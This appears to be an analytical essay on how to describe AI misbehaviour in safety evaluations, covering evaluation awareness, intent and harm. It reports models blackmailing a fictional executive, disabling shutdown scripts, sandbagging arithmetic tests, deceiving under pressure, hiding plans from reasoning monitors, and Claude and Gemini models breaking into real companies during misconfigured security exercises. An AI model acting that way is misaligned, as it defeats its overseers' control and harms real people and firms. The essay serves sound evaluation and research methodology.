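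Each step makes sense if the model believed the lab was real, but also if it was writing a good story about an AI in a lab, since a character who fools Maya needs a plan. The model's failure to mention testing is weak evidence that it believed this, because Lynch and colleagues picked their main examples from transcripts without such a remark, and they warn that its absence doesn't rule out subtler forms of awareness. It is accurate to write "Gemini secretly altered a simulated training run", but "Gemini deceived its employer" should at least include the word "simulated".

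### Telling a model that the harm is real

An obvious experiment is to tell the model the scenario is real and see whether it behaves differently. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, did this with the blackmail scenario and a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They added a statement that the mailbox was a live corporate account and that an automatic scheduler sent the messages about the time. In their version of the scenario, the model had no assigned goal and faced only the threat of shutdown.

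| Where the statement stood | Runs with blackmail, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| No statement | 13 |
| In a special tag for facts | 8 |
| In the system prompt | 13 |
| In the user's message | 20 |

The statement did not clearly change the rate. With 13 cases in 120 runs, a true rate between about 6% and 18% would be unsurprising, and the other three results all fall in that range. The gap between 8 and 20 cases is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the widest of several possible comparisons. If the gap is real, the sentence's position mattered more than its presence, which would be odd if the sentence worked by changing what the agent believed.

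The evidence does not show that models blackmail people whether or not they think the people exist. The model had voiced suspicion of a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so there was little doubt for the statement to remove. There is also no evidence that the statement changed what the model believed. Sutradhar and Roger "do not claim belief" for facts about the model's own situation, because a model may act on such a fact merely by going along with it.

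The model was also unusual because it had been trained to act on any fact placed in the tag, then rewarded for doing so without naming the tag or the prompt as the source. This makes it hard to know what to conclude when the model doesn't mention the prompt. The training also changed its behavior in other ways. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs, while the retrained model did so in only 33 of 240.

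Sutradhar and Roger looked past the model's words by decoding the internal activity of a smaller Qwen model. They took the ten words that each internal state pointed to most strongly and counted those such as "false" and "wrong". Before training, the model averaged about 0.5 such words after reading a false claim and almost none after a true one. After training, it averaged almost none for either. They tested claims about the world, such as what the capital of Canada is. Applying the same method to the claim "this mailbox is live" would give much better evidence of whether an agent took the scenario to be real than another count of threatening emails would.

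Other studies have found that whether a model accepts a scenario as real may not predict how it acts. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models in simulated crimes, told eight models in some runs that a user was carrying out the models' plans in the real world. DeepSeek R1 rated one version of this claim credible in 94.5% of runs, yet its other answers hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated the claim credible, but its refusals rose from 4.5% to 73.2% when the prompt combined the claim with a statement about responsibility. That statement also had a large effect on its own, so the model may have been reacting to a stern tone.

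Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 openly available models. On average, the models complied with 18% of them. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered this to about 12%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to about 13%. Models seem to become more careful when a prompt suggests that somebody will care about the answer, whether that is a victim or a grader.

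### The role-play account

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one belief behind all these runs. In *Role-play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. People can then say that the character "wants" or "believes" something without crediting the model with human traits it lacks.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* compares the model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a character beforehand. This is more accurate than comparing it to an actor who has studied one scripted part. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model keeps all of them available, some more probable than others. Each new sentence rules some of them out.

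Given the same inbox, the original Qwen model blackmailed Kyle in about half its runs. That is hard to explain if the model has one settled view of whether Kyle exists. On the role-play account, the prompt fits both a ruthless Alex and a resigned one, and each run produces one or the other. The Alex who writes the threat believes that Kyle exists, as Macbeth believes that Duncan exists, but it may not make sense to ask whether the model believes it.

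The character's beliefs are still useful for explaining what happens. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two friends playing a tabletop role-playing game, one speaking as a queen and the other reacting. Nobody could follow the exchange without referring to what the queen thinks and wants, even though she doesn't exist. In the same way, "Alex threatened Kyle because Kyle was about to shut Alex down" can be a good explanation without the writer claiming anything about the model.

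The findings of Kutasov and colleagues are the best evidence for the view that the model is continuing a story, because the view predicts them. A model continuing a story should behave worse under a stranger's name than under its own, and better after reading stories about decent AIs. In other cases, the view can explain opposite outcomes, so it doesn't help anyone predict which will occur. If blackmail rises when the prompt describes a real office, one can say that the story has become a more serious thriller, and if it falls, that the character has become more responsible.

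It is also uncertain how fully a model takes on a character assigned by a prompt. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent harm directed at themselves, points out that roles can be nested, with a model playing an assistant that plays somebody else. It also found that models without chat training, when told they were Maria, tended to repeat "I am Maria" over and over, which is weak evidence that they had taken on the character.

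The usual reply is that a model playing a character can still do real damage if it has real tools. Lynch and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory. An autonomous agent was running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions to act on its user's behalf. The agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The model may have been playing a wronged programmer, but the maintainer was a real person and the post was public.

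Role-play is therefore a reason to avoid words that imply the model understood what it was doing, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent connected. The sentence "The agent published an attack on a man who had rejected its code" is true whether or not the agent was role-playing.

### Recognising a test and knowing that one is in it

Reports that models "know when they are being tested" often rest on asking a model whether a finished transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 746 transcripts and 12 models. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting.

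The ability that matters for the label is recognizing that one's own situation is simulated, which is different from telling simulated scenarios from real ones when asked. A film buff who can tell photographs of a set from photographs of a street can still fail to notice that the street they are walking down is a set. Summerfield and colleagues call the ability to tell them apart third-party understanding, and the ability to use that information about one's own situation first-party understanding. Li and colleagues measure only third-party understanding. They treat it as an upper limit on first-party understanding, since a model that can't tell the two kinds of scenario apart when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

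A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from benchmarks made up of practical tasks. When they asked where the transcripts came from, the model mostly answered that they were tests. But when they asked whether the motive in the same transcripts was to get something done or to measure performance, it nearly always chose getting something done. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can consist of real work. A headline saying that the model "knew" or "didn't know" it was a test would therefore depend on which question the researchers had picked.

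Models may also be distinguishing tests from real use by their format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined a standard probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, that seemed to detect when a small Llama model was being tested. When Devbunova rewrote real chatbot requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests. A new probe, trained on examples that separated format from purpose, reduced this error to 7.2%. The model's internal activity therefore did contain information about purpose, but the standard probe had been detecting format.

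Neither probe flagged any of the harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as a test. Staged scenarios like the one with Kyle don't look like exams either, so a probe that works on exam questions may be useless for them.

Even a good internal signal doesn't predict what a model will say. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two prompt by prompt in six models. All six distinguished tests from ordinary conversations internally, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test. The correlation between the internal signal and written remarks about testing was always below 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a model's silence was almost no guide to its internal signal. Remarks about testing did become more common in the models where the researchers artificially pushed the signal towards "test".

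"Evaluation awareness" can therefore mean that a model sorts transcripts well, that it remarks on being tested, that a probe finds a signal inside it, or that it behaves differently when it has reason to suspect a test. Nayan and colleagues tested 15 correlations between their measures of this kind and found only one that was significant. Writers who use the phrase should specify which of these the study measured.

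### How to check for belief

It is best to begin with the log, especially what the model read and wrote before the act. If the model never opened the email about the affair, the question of belief doesn't arise. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) builds this check into the software. A harmful command works only if the model supplies an identifier that appears in the body of a message, so the model can't do the harm without having read the facts. Somebody should also read the act itself, because in a few of the study's runs the automated judge counted a polite request as a threat.

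The most useful signs are actions that would make sense only if the model believed the setting was real, or only if it believed the setting was staged. Examples include looking up whether the company exists and trying a forbidden command to see whether anything happens. Eloquent concern for the victim and careful concealment are weak evidence, since a well-written fictional character would show both.

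After that come the comparison runs. A study that uses a word like "blackmail" as more than a name for what happened in the story should have most of these:

1. The same scenario with a harmless way out that would also work. If the model takes it, the threat was a product of the narrow choice.
2. The same scenario with an explicit statement that it is a drill, and again with a statement that it is live. If the rate is the same in both, the model's conduct doesn't depend on what it has been told about the victim.
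3. The same statement in different parts of the prompt, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length in its place. The Qwen results show that position alone may shift a count.
4. Runs with and without any question about testing, in case asking the question changes the behaviour.
5. A different name for the AI. A large change suggests that the model is following the part it has been given.
6. Ordinary work in the same software. The UK AI Security Institute used records of its own staff's coding sessions for this, which helps to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings.

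The number of runs matters as much as the design. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, as Lynch and colleagues say of their own twenty, but 120 were too few to tell whether the statement to Qwen had any effect.

A model's own statement about its situation is some evidence of whether it took the scenario to be real, and the strength of that evidence depends on when the statement came and whether someone asked for it. An unprompted remark before the act, such as "this looks like a test", is decent evidence that the possibility figured in the model's reasoning and may have affected what it did next. An answer to a direct question is weaker evidence, because the question suggests the answer. An explanation after the act is weaker still, and silence is almost no evidence. A model's remark that nothing is real can also be wrong, as the cybersecurity tests of 2026 showed.

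It is safest to report what the model wrote without treating it as proof of what the model believed. For example, readers can check the sentence "In the runs where Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real, it sent the threat about 55% of the time" against the transcripts. Supporting the claim that "Claude blackmailed a man it believed was real" would take several of the comparisons above, and so far nobody has published a set of them that does so.

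## Whether the agent intended the result

An agent that believes its situation is real can still cause harm by accident, like a driver who skids into a parked car. But words such as "sabotage", "blackmail" and "theft" imply that the agent acted because of the result it expected.

We can usually judge what a person intended by asking them, or by imagining what we would have wanted in their place. Neither method is reliable for a language model, so researchers have looked for definitions of intent that they can test by changing the situation and watching what the agent does.

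### If the result were already certain

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to act if something else were sure to cause that outcome. A woman who waters her plants intends to make them grow, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

This separates aims from side effects. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys somebody else's car. He wouldn't have lit the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

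More exactly, let *a* be the act, *b* an alternative and *o* the outcome. The agent intended *o* if, by its own lights,

value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with *o* guaranteed

where *o* can be a set of several outcomes, provided that none of them is superfluous. A donor might give to charity both to help people and to save tax, and go on giving if only one of these were guaranteed. If guaranteeing both would stop the donations, the donor intended both. The charity's newsletter, which also arrives, makes no difference and was a side effect.

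An agent also intends the means it uses to reach its goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to stay switched on until it has done so. If it fends off someone reaching for the switch, it intends to prevent the shutdown, but only as a means of fetching the coffee.

An observer can't see what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to a program that other researchers had trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin therefore didn't fully explain its behaviour, although it would have seemed to for anyone watching the original game.

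The two versions agree only for an agent that always picks its best option and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. Language models meet that condition loosely at best, and the behavioural test can give badly wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention to the danger. A change in behaviour shows that the added sentence had an effect, but the tester still has to work out why.

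### A simulated theft, tested

Suppose a character in a town like Emergence World is nearly out of energy and steals five credits from a neighbour. A tester can rerun the scene from the same point, changing one fact in the prompt each time.

| Change to the scene | What it suggests if the thefts stop |
|---|---|
| Any other action this turn would also bring the character five credits | It stole to get the credits |
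| Every recharging point is broken until after its energy runs out | It wanted the credits in order to stay alive |
| The neighbour's credits will expire at midnight, whatever anyone does | It stole to leave the neighbour with nothing |
| The role description no longer tells the character to take what it can | It was following its role |

The details of these changes matter. If the tester paid the character five credits whether or not it stole, a greedy character would still have a reason to steal five more. If the tester emptied the neighbour's account straight away, the thefts would stop because there was nothing left to take.

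Suppose the character steals in 16 of 20 runs of the original scene, but in only two when it could get the credits another way and three when recharging is impossible. Each of the other changes leaves the count at about 16. It would then be fair to write that the character "took a neighbour's credits to stay alive", but wrong to write that it "set out to ruin a neighbour", because the neighbour's loss was a side effect.

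Someone can be guilty of a harm that was only a side effect of what they meant to do, if they were practically certain it would follow. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in Britain it can be enough to prove murder. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adapts the earlier definitions of intent that Ward and colleagues built on so that they cover oblique intent too.

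Ashton's companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), predicts that algorithms will more often commit crimes as a side effect than as an aim. That seems right for agents that people give ordinary jobs, so "the agent wasn't trying to hurt anyone" is often true but a weak defence. The evidence is also easier to collect. For the simulated theft, a tester would need to show only that the model foresaw the loss, and the command's description states that loss.

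### The shutdown dispute

The best test case for claims about machine intent is an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade told models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model saw a warning that using the command again would shut it down. Some models disabled the shutdown step and went on with the maths, and many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

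Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later published results for 13 models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt said to shut down even if this interrupted its task. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

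Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, is the main challenge to the survival reading. They built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; the shutdown message comes as a surprise | 7% |
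| The same, with advance warning to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the way to comply is to keep calling the command | 100% |
| The same, and the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate is less alarming than it looks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini called the command immediately, so the other 93% includes runs in which it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so its 88% to 95% isn't comparable to the 93%.

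The prompt in the third row also makes two changes at once: it gives shutdown priority, and it explains how to comply, because Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Nobody can tell from these runs how much each change contributed. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts worked less well than the ones the two had written.

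The last two rows are the most informative about intent. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted hardest when it was about to be wiped, and should have kept resisting after the maths was finished. Gemini did neither, and o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version.

The last row is close to Ward and colleagues' test. When the task was already complete, the model no longer had to avoid shutdown to finish it, and it complied, as the coffee robot would. So where a model renamed or disabled the shutdown script, it can be accurate to write that it did so "in order to finish the task", while "in order to survive" goes beyond the evidence. Ambiguous instructions explain why the model faced the conflict, but they don't make its disabling of the script accidental.

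In a third of the surprise-shutdown runs where Gemini failed to comply, it considered in its reasoning that the message might be part of the puzzle. Failures were much rarer after a warning, but Gemini considered this possibility in 89% of them. In those runs the model may have been trying to win a game, much as a player in an escape room tries to get around a voice that threatens to end the game.

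### The reply about useful subgoals

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it had missed the point. Staying on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to conclude that it should avoid shutdown. Philosophers call such a subgoal instrumentally convergent. The commenter said a firm instruction had merely outweighed this reasoning in the experiments, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful subgoal in advance.

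A co-author of the post replied by distinguishing two tendencies. A model may avoid shutdown because the prompt has given it a task that shutdown would interrupt, or it may have a general tendency to preserve itself across situations. The first tendency is enough to explain the experiment's result. If a sentence in the prompt can reliably override that tendency, the co-author is much less worried. The commenter was not reassured, because a system that concludes afresh in every conversation that staying on is useful could be about as dangerous as one that permanently wants to stay on.

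Intuitive judgements about "survival instincts" don't help here, because both sides accept that the task influenced the model's behaviour. They disagree about how much danger that implies. Thorstad adds a reason not to assume the worst, which is that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Even if survival serves one of those goals, the agent may not pursue it overall.

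Grok 4 is the hardest case for the view that confusion explains all resistance to shutdown. When an agent is told to shut down even if this interrupts its task, and it keeps working, it isn't obvious that it misunderstood. But Google DeepMind didn't run its controls on Grok 4, so the model's reason for resisting is unknown. Thorstad also points out that the experiment covered only one task, with nothing important at stake.

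A similar argument followed over sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya told models that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would stop their deployment and cause some of their abilities to be removed. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below the limit in 60.5% of runs. In its reasoning, it often quoted a sentence about determining whether it "can be deployed", and it seems to have concluded that its users wanted a low score. After changes meant to make the users' wishes clearer, its rate fell to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero.

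These changes also moved the threat to a less prominent place, under a note suggesting that models wouldn't see it. The changes may therefore have weakened the threat as well as removing the ambiguity. In the comments on *Why did my model do that?* (2026), a companion post, a reader disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. The researchers agreed that they had put their conclusion too strongly, since they couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

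### What the ape researchers left out

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. She could have been inventing a compound noun, or signing for the water and then for the bird.

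The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what he signed. The recordings showed that trainers had been unwittingly prompting him. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Most of what he did fitted a simple explanation, that he kept signing until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing comparison conditions, vague theories and language that claims too much. One study of models playing chess counted unexpected moves as attempted hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. The model might also have been playing badly, and a researcher who looks only for scheming will mistake bad moves for evidence of it.

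The comparison is fair to many of the studies, but researchers can rerun a language model from the same moment a thousand times in an afternoon, changing one detail of the prompt. Terrace couldn't replay a moment with Nim and change one of the trainer's gestures, so researchers who study models have less excuse for judging motive by an observer's impression.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence supports only a claim about how often the behaviour occurs. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters, such as misleading people who rely on the agent. Causal-mechanistic evidence identifies why the behaviour happens, which requires deliberately changing the suspected cause and testing other explanations. Gupta and colleagues advise readers to treat any claim about intent as unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence.

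Causal-mechanistic evidence sometimes requires looking inside the model. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which removing a pattern of internal activity made models stop refusing harmful requests but barely changed their other abilities. But the cause can also be a training signal or something in the prompt, so Google DeepMind's runs are good causal-mechanistic evidence for the narrow claim that conflicting instructions caused the resistance. The original resistance rates, however high, are only behavioural evidence.

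Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, would reserve "intent" for behaviour that comes from a lasting component inside the model and reappears in different contexts. Their practical reason is that if such a component exists, training the model not to repeat one incident won't prevent the next. This is a sensible standard for a developer deciding what to fix, though it is stricter than everyday speech, in which a person can intend something just once.

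### Why intentional words are useful

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended describing machines with words like "wants" and "believes", on grounds that don't depend on what goes on inside them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his argument with his example of a chess program. The easiest way to predict the program's next move is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen or believes that a bishop is under threat. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and one can adopt it without deciding whether the program has a mind.

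On this view, refusing to use words like "trying" makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict. An operator who knows that an agent is trying to get round a block can expect it to look for another way when a command fails, which they couldn't tell from the commands alone. Safety staff need to make such predictions before anyone has finished studying the model's internals.

An experiment in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows how much the words can explain. Personal agents had to divide up work for four employees in a simulated office. Private messages revealed that two employees, Alice and Carol, refused to work with their colleague Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to. Other agents kept asking for reasons, and the system prompt told every agent to keep confidences.

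Among agents running on openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that Alice was better suited to the other task. Nobody had told them to lie. Saying that Alice's agent is trying to keep her away from Bob without revealing why explains its excuses, evasions and refusal to give way in a way that a list of its messages doesn't.

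This is a good argument for using the words, and it also gives us a way to test them. "The model wants to survive" and "the model wants to finish its task" are both intentional descriptions, and both fit a case where a model disables a shutdown script. But they predict different behaviour once the task is done, and only the second predicted Gemini's behaviour correctly. Someone who attributes a motive because it predicts behaviour should be ready to give it up when the prediction fails.

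A good prediction doesn't establish blame either. People say that a chess program wants to win without thinking it deserves the prize. Taraz and colleagues define deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief, and leave intent out of their labels. Gupta and colleagues also accept words such as "deception" where a study defines them by something observable. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it seems, and is mostly about what readers will assume when a study doesn't define the word.

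### Can one trust the written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it often contains sentences that look like confessions, such as a plan to hide something. These sentences are evidence of intent only if they influence the act and give the real reason for it.

There is good evidence that a model's reasoning can influence what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted models that were choosing moves on a grid and added a sentence claiming that a different move was correct. When a model had been less than 70% likely to make the move it would otherwise have made, it switched to the suggested one every time. Even when it had been at least 95% likely, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Since the added sentence wasn't the model's own, the result also shows that a model can act on a reason it didn't come up with.

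It is more doubtful whether the reason in the text is the real one. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a funding email to improve and a company file showing that the product helped a government track an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the file cut the rate to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change, but ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

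How often the model disclosed the surveillance also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. If it had acted on ethics alone, one would expect it to tell the regulator more often than it did. Aditya and Gerson drew their list of possible motives from the model's reasoning, and found which ones made a difference by changing the prompt.

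Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative about its intent. Summerfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that when developers monitored this reasoning to prevent cheating, the models learned to leave their real plans out of it. Anyone who counts written admissions of intent could mistake such a model for an honest one.

That needn't mean the models wanted to conceal anything. Training that penalises reasoning that mentions cheating will tend to produce reasoning that doesn't mention it. But after such training, an innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence of innocence. A stated plan is better evidence than silence, especially if it names a step that the model then takes, but it still needs the kind of check that Aditya and Gerson ran. Taraz and colleagues treat written reasoning as "snapshots" for this reason. Their agents often noted evidence against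 a claim and then decided that the claim wasn't false, so even a full transcript is hard to read as a knowing lie.

### How to check for intent

An evaluator can start by listing everything in the set-up that pushes the agent towards the act: a threat, a reward, an urgent goal, a role, or a note that suggests both the act and an excuse for it. The evaluator can then remove each in turn, followed by several together. In the funding-email study, disclosure fell to about 3% only after the researchers removed several motives at once.

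*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one addition to a prompt can make a model deceive far more often. The two tasks in each of its 1,532 pairs differ only in whether the prompt adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. On long tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 1.5% of the neutral versions and 47.8% of the versions with an addition. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% to 99.6%, and Claude Opus 5's from 58.3% to 83.3%. A reporter who saw only the neutral results would therefore call Grok more honest than Claude, though the ranking reverses in the other versions.

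A rise like this doesn't by itself reveal an aim, since the agent may have taken the pressure as a hint about what its user wanted. Adding a harmless route to the same goal can help. In the shutdown experiment, this could be a button that saves the answers and lets the model resume later. If the model presses it and then shuts down, it was protecting its work. If it ignores the button and disables the script anyway, the explanation based on the task becomes less plausible.

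The next check is to repeat the scenario without the threatening details. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. Nobody will call the model a threat to humanity if it wavers between them, though the conflict has the same form as in many of the frightening studies. For the maths problems, the warning could be that the next command will switch off the classroom projector and end the quiz. If the model avoids this as often as it avoids its own shutdown, it is probably not acting out of concern for itself.

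After that, the verb should go no further than the results. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) is a good model of restraint. A small model chose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and the study treats a preference for KEEP as a response that resembles self-preservation, without claiming a motive or an intention. For the disabled shutdown script, the choices look like this:

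| What the tests have shown | Wording they support |
|---|---|
| The act is in the log | "The model disabled the shutdown script" |
| Such acts reliably defeat shutdown in realistic settings | "The model's behaviour can prevent operators from stopping it" |
| The act stops when the task is already finished, and other explanations fail | "The model disabled the script in order to finish its task" |
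| The act continues with no task left, clear orders to stop and a harmless way to save the work, but not when only a projector is at stake | "The model acted to keep itself running" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit the third wording best, at least in the runs where it tampered with the script and didn't treat the scenario as a puzzle. The published rates for Grok 4 support only the first wording.

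## Whether harm followed, or would follow outside the test

A model can deliberately disable a shutdown script without hurting anyone when the script exists only for the test. It can also hurt people while writing that nothing around it is real. The table shows each combination of what the agent wrote about its situation and what the situation was.

| | The situation was real | The situation was simulated |
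|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote that it was real | Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that it had recognised as real | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional Kyle in about 55% of such runs |
| The agent wrote that it was simulated | Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which outsiders installed | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of such runs |

Only the cases in the "real" column can have a victim, and the organisations involved can usually confirm whether there was one. Establishing which row a case belongs in is much harder. Both models in the "real" column had read the same false statement that they had no internet access, but they ended up in different rows.

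### Four break-ins during tests

Both of those cases come from the capture-the-flag exercises in which a configuration error connected Claude models to the internet. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, covering seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. An outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

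| Model | What it reached | What it wrote about the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed its package, and one security company's live database | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | User records at a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in one run it also deleted a user's account | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
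| An internal research model | One outside company's files and systems | First a replica of the internet, then other competitors' targets | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | One outside system, including one person's private details | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its budget of text |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's system leaked login details during the check, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database. That company was a victim in the ordinary sense, but it would be misleading to say that malware infected 15 firms.

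In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs had done the most serious damage, because the model had reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In September, it was most worried by Mythos 5's conduct. The worst harm and the worst conduct therefore occurred in different incidents, and a single severity score for "the Anthropic hacks" would hide that difference.

### The evidence Mythos 5 explained away

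Early on, Mythos 5 found that a sign-up page had bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package for real would be an attack and unacceptable, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It took a calendar date in 2026 as evidence that the scene was staged. Later, when security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors.

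A person who had been told there was no internet might also explain away the first few oddities. To find out how ambiguous the evidence was, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. With more evidence that the internet was real, added just before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, roughly the same share as before. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never used that route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a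 simulated way to publish the package.

"It thought it was a game" is therefore a weak excuse. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. But it would also be wrong to say that Mythos 5 knowingly attacked real people, because the one unmistakable statement did stop it. It seems to have continued as long as the evidence left any room for doubt.

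The model's internal activity slightly supports the idea that it had doubts about the environment being simulated that it didn't write down. Anthropic used a tool that turns this activity into sentences, and found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 steps where the model's text called the environment simulated. Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive because the tool can produce false statements.

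### Reckless, but without concealment

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to open an account, which is unusual in a security exercise, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and almost never asked whether it had permission.

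In criminal law, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and Mythos 5's run comes closer to that than anything in the simulated towns. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. A defence lawyer would argue that the model no longer recognised the risk when it published, and a prosecutor would reply that it had recognised the risk earlier and reasoned it away. Nobody has established that the model was aware of anything in the way a person is, so "conduct that Anthropic called reckless" is safer wording than "reckless" alone.

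The assessment found no sign that Claude tried to hide evidence of what it had done, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but another configuration error had disabled the command for giving up. Words such as "cover-up" and "conspiracy" therefore don't fit these four incidents, and neither does "escape", because the route to the internet was open.

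Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that the model's account of its actions depended partly on who would read it. That is different from hiding evidence, but it is hard to square with the finding on concealment.

### Google, Meta and the question of permission

In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the protected systems of three companies during a test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had run this test too, and blamed human error for the choice of a fictional company name that overlapped with a real internet domain. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that it did no damage, and that this was not misalignment.

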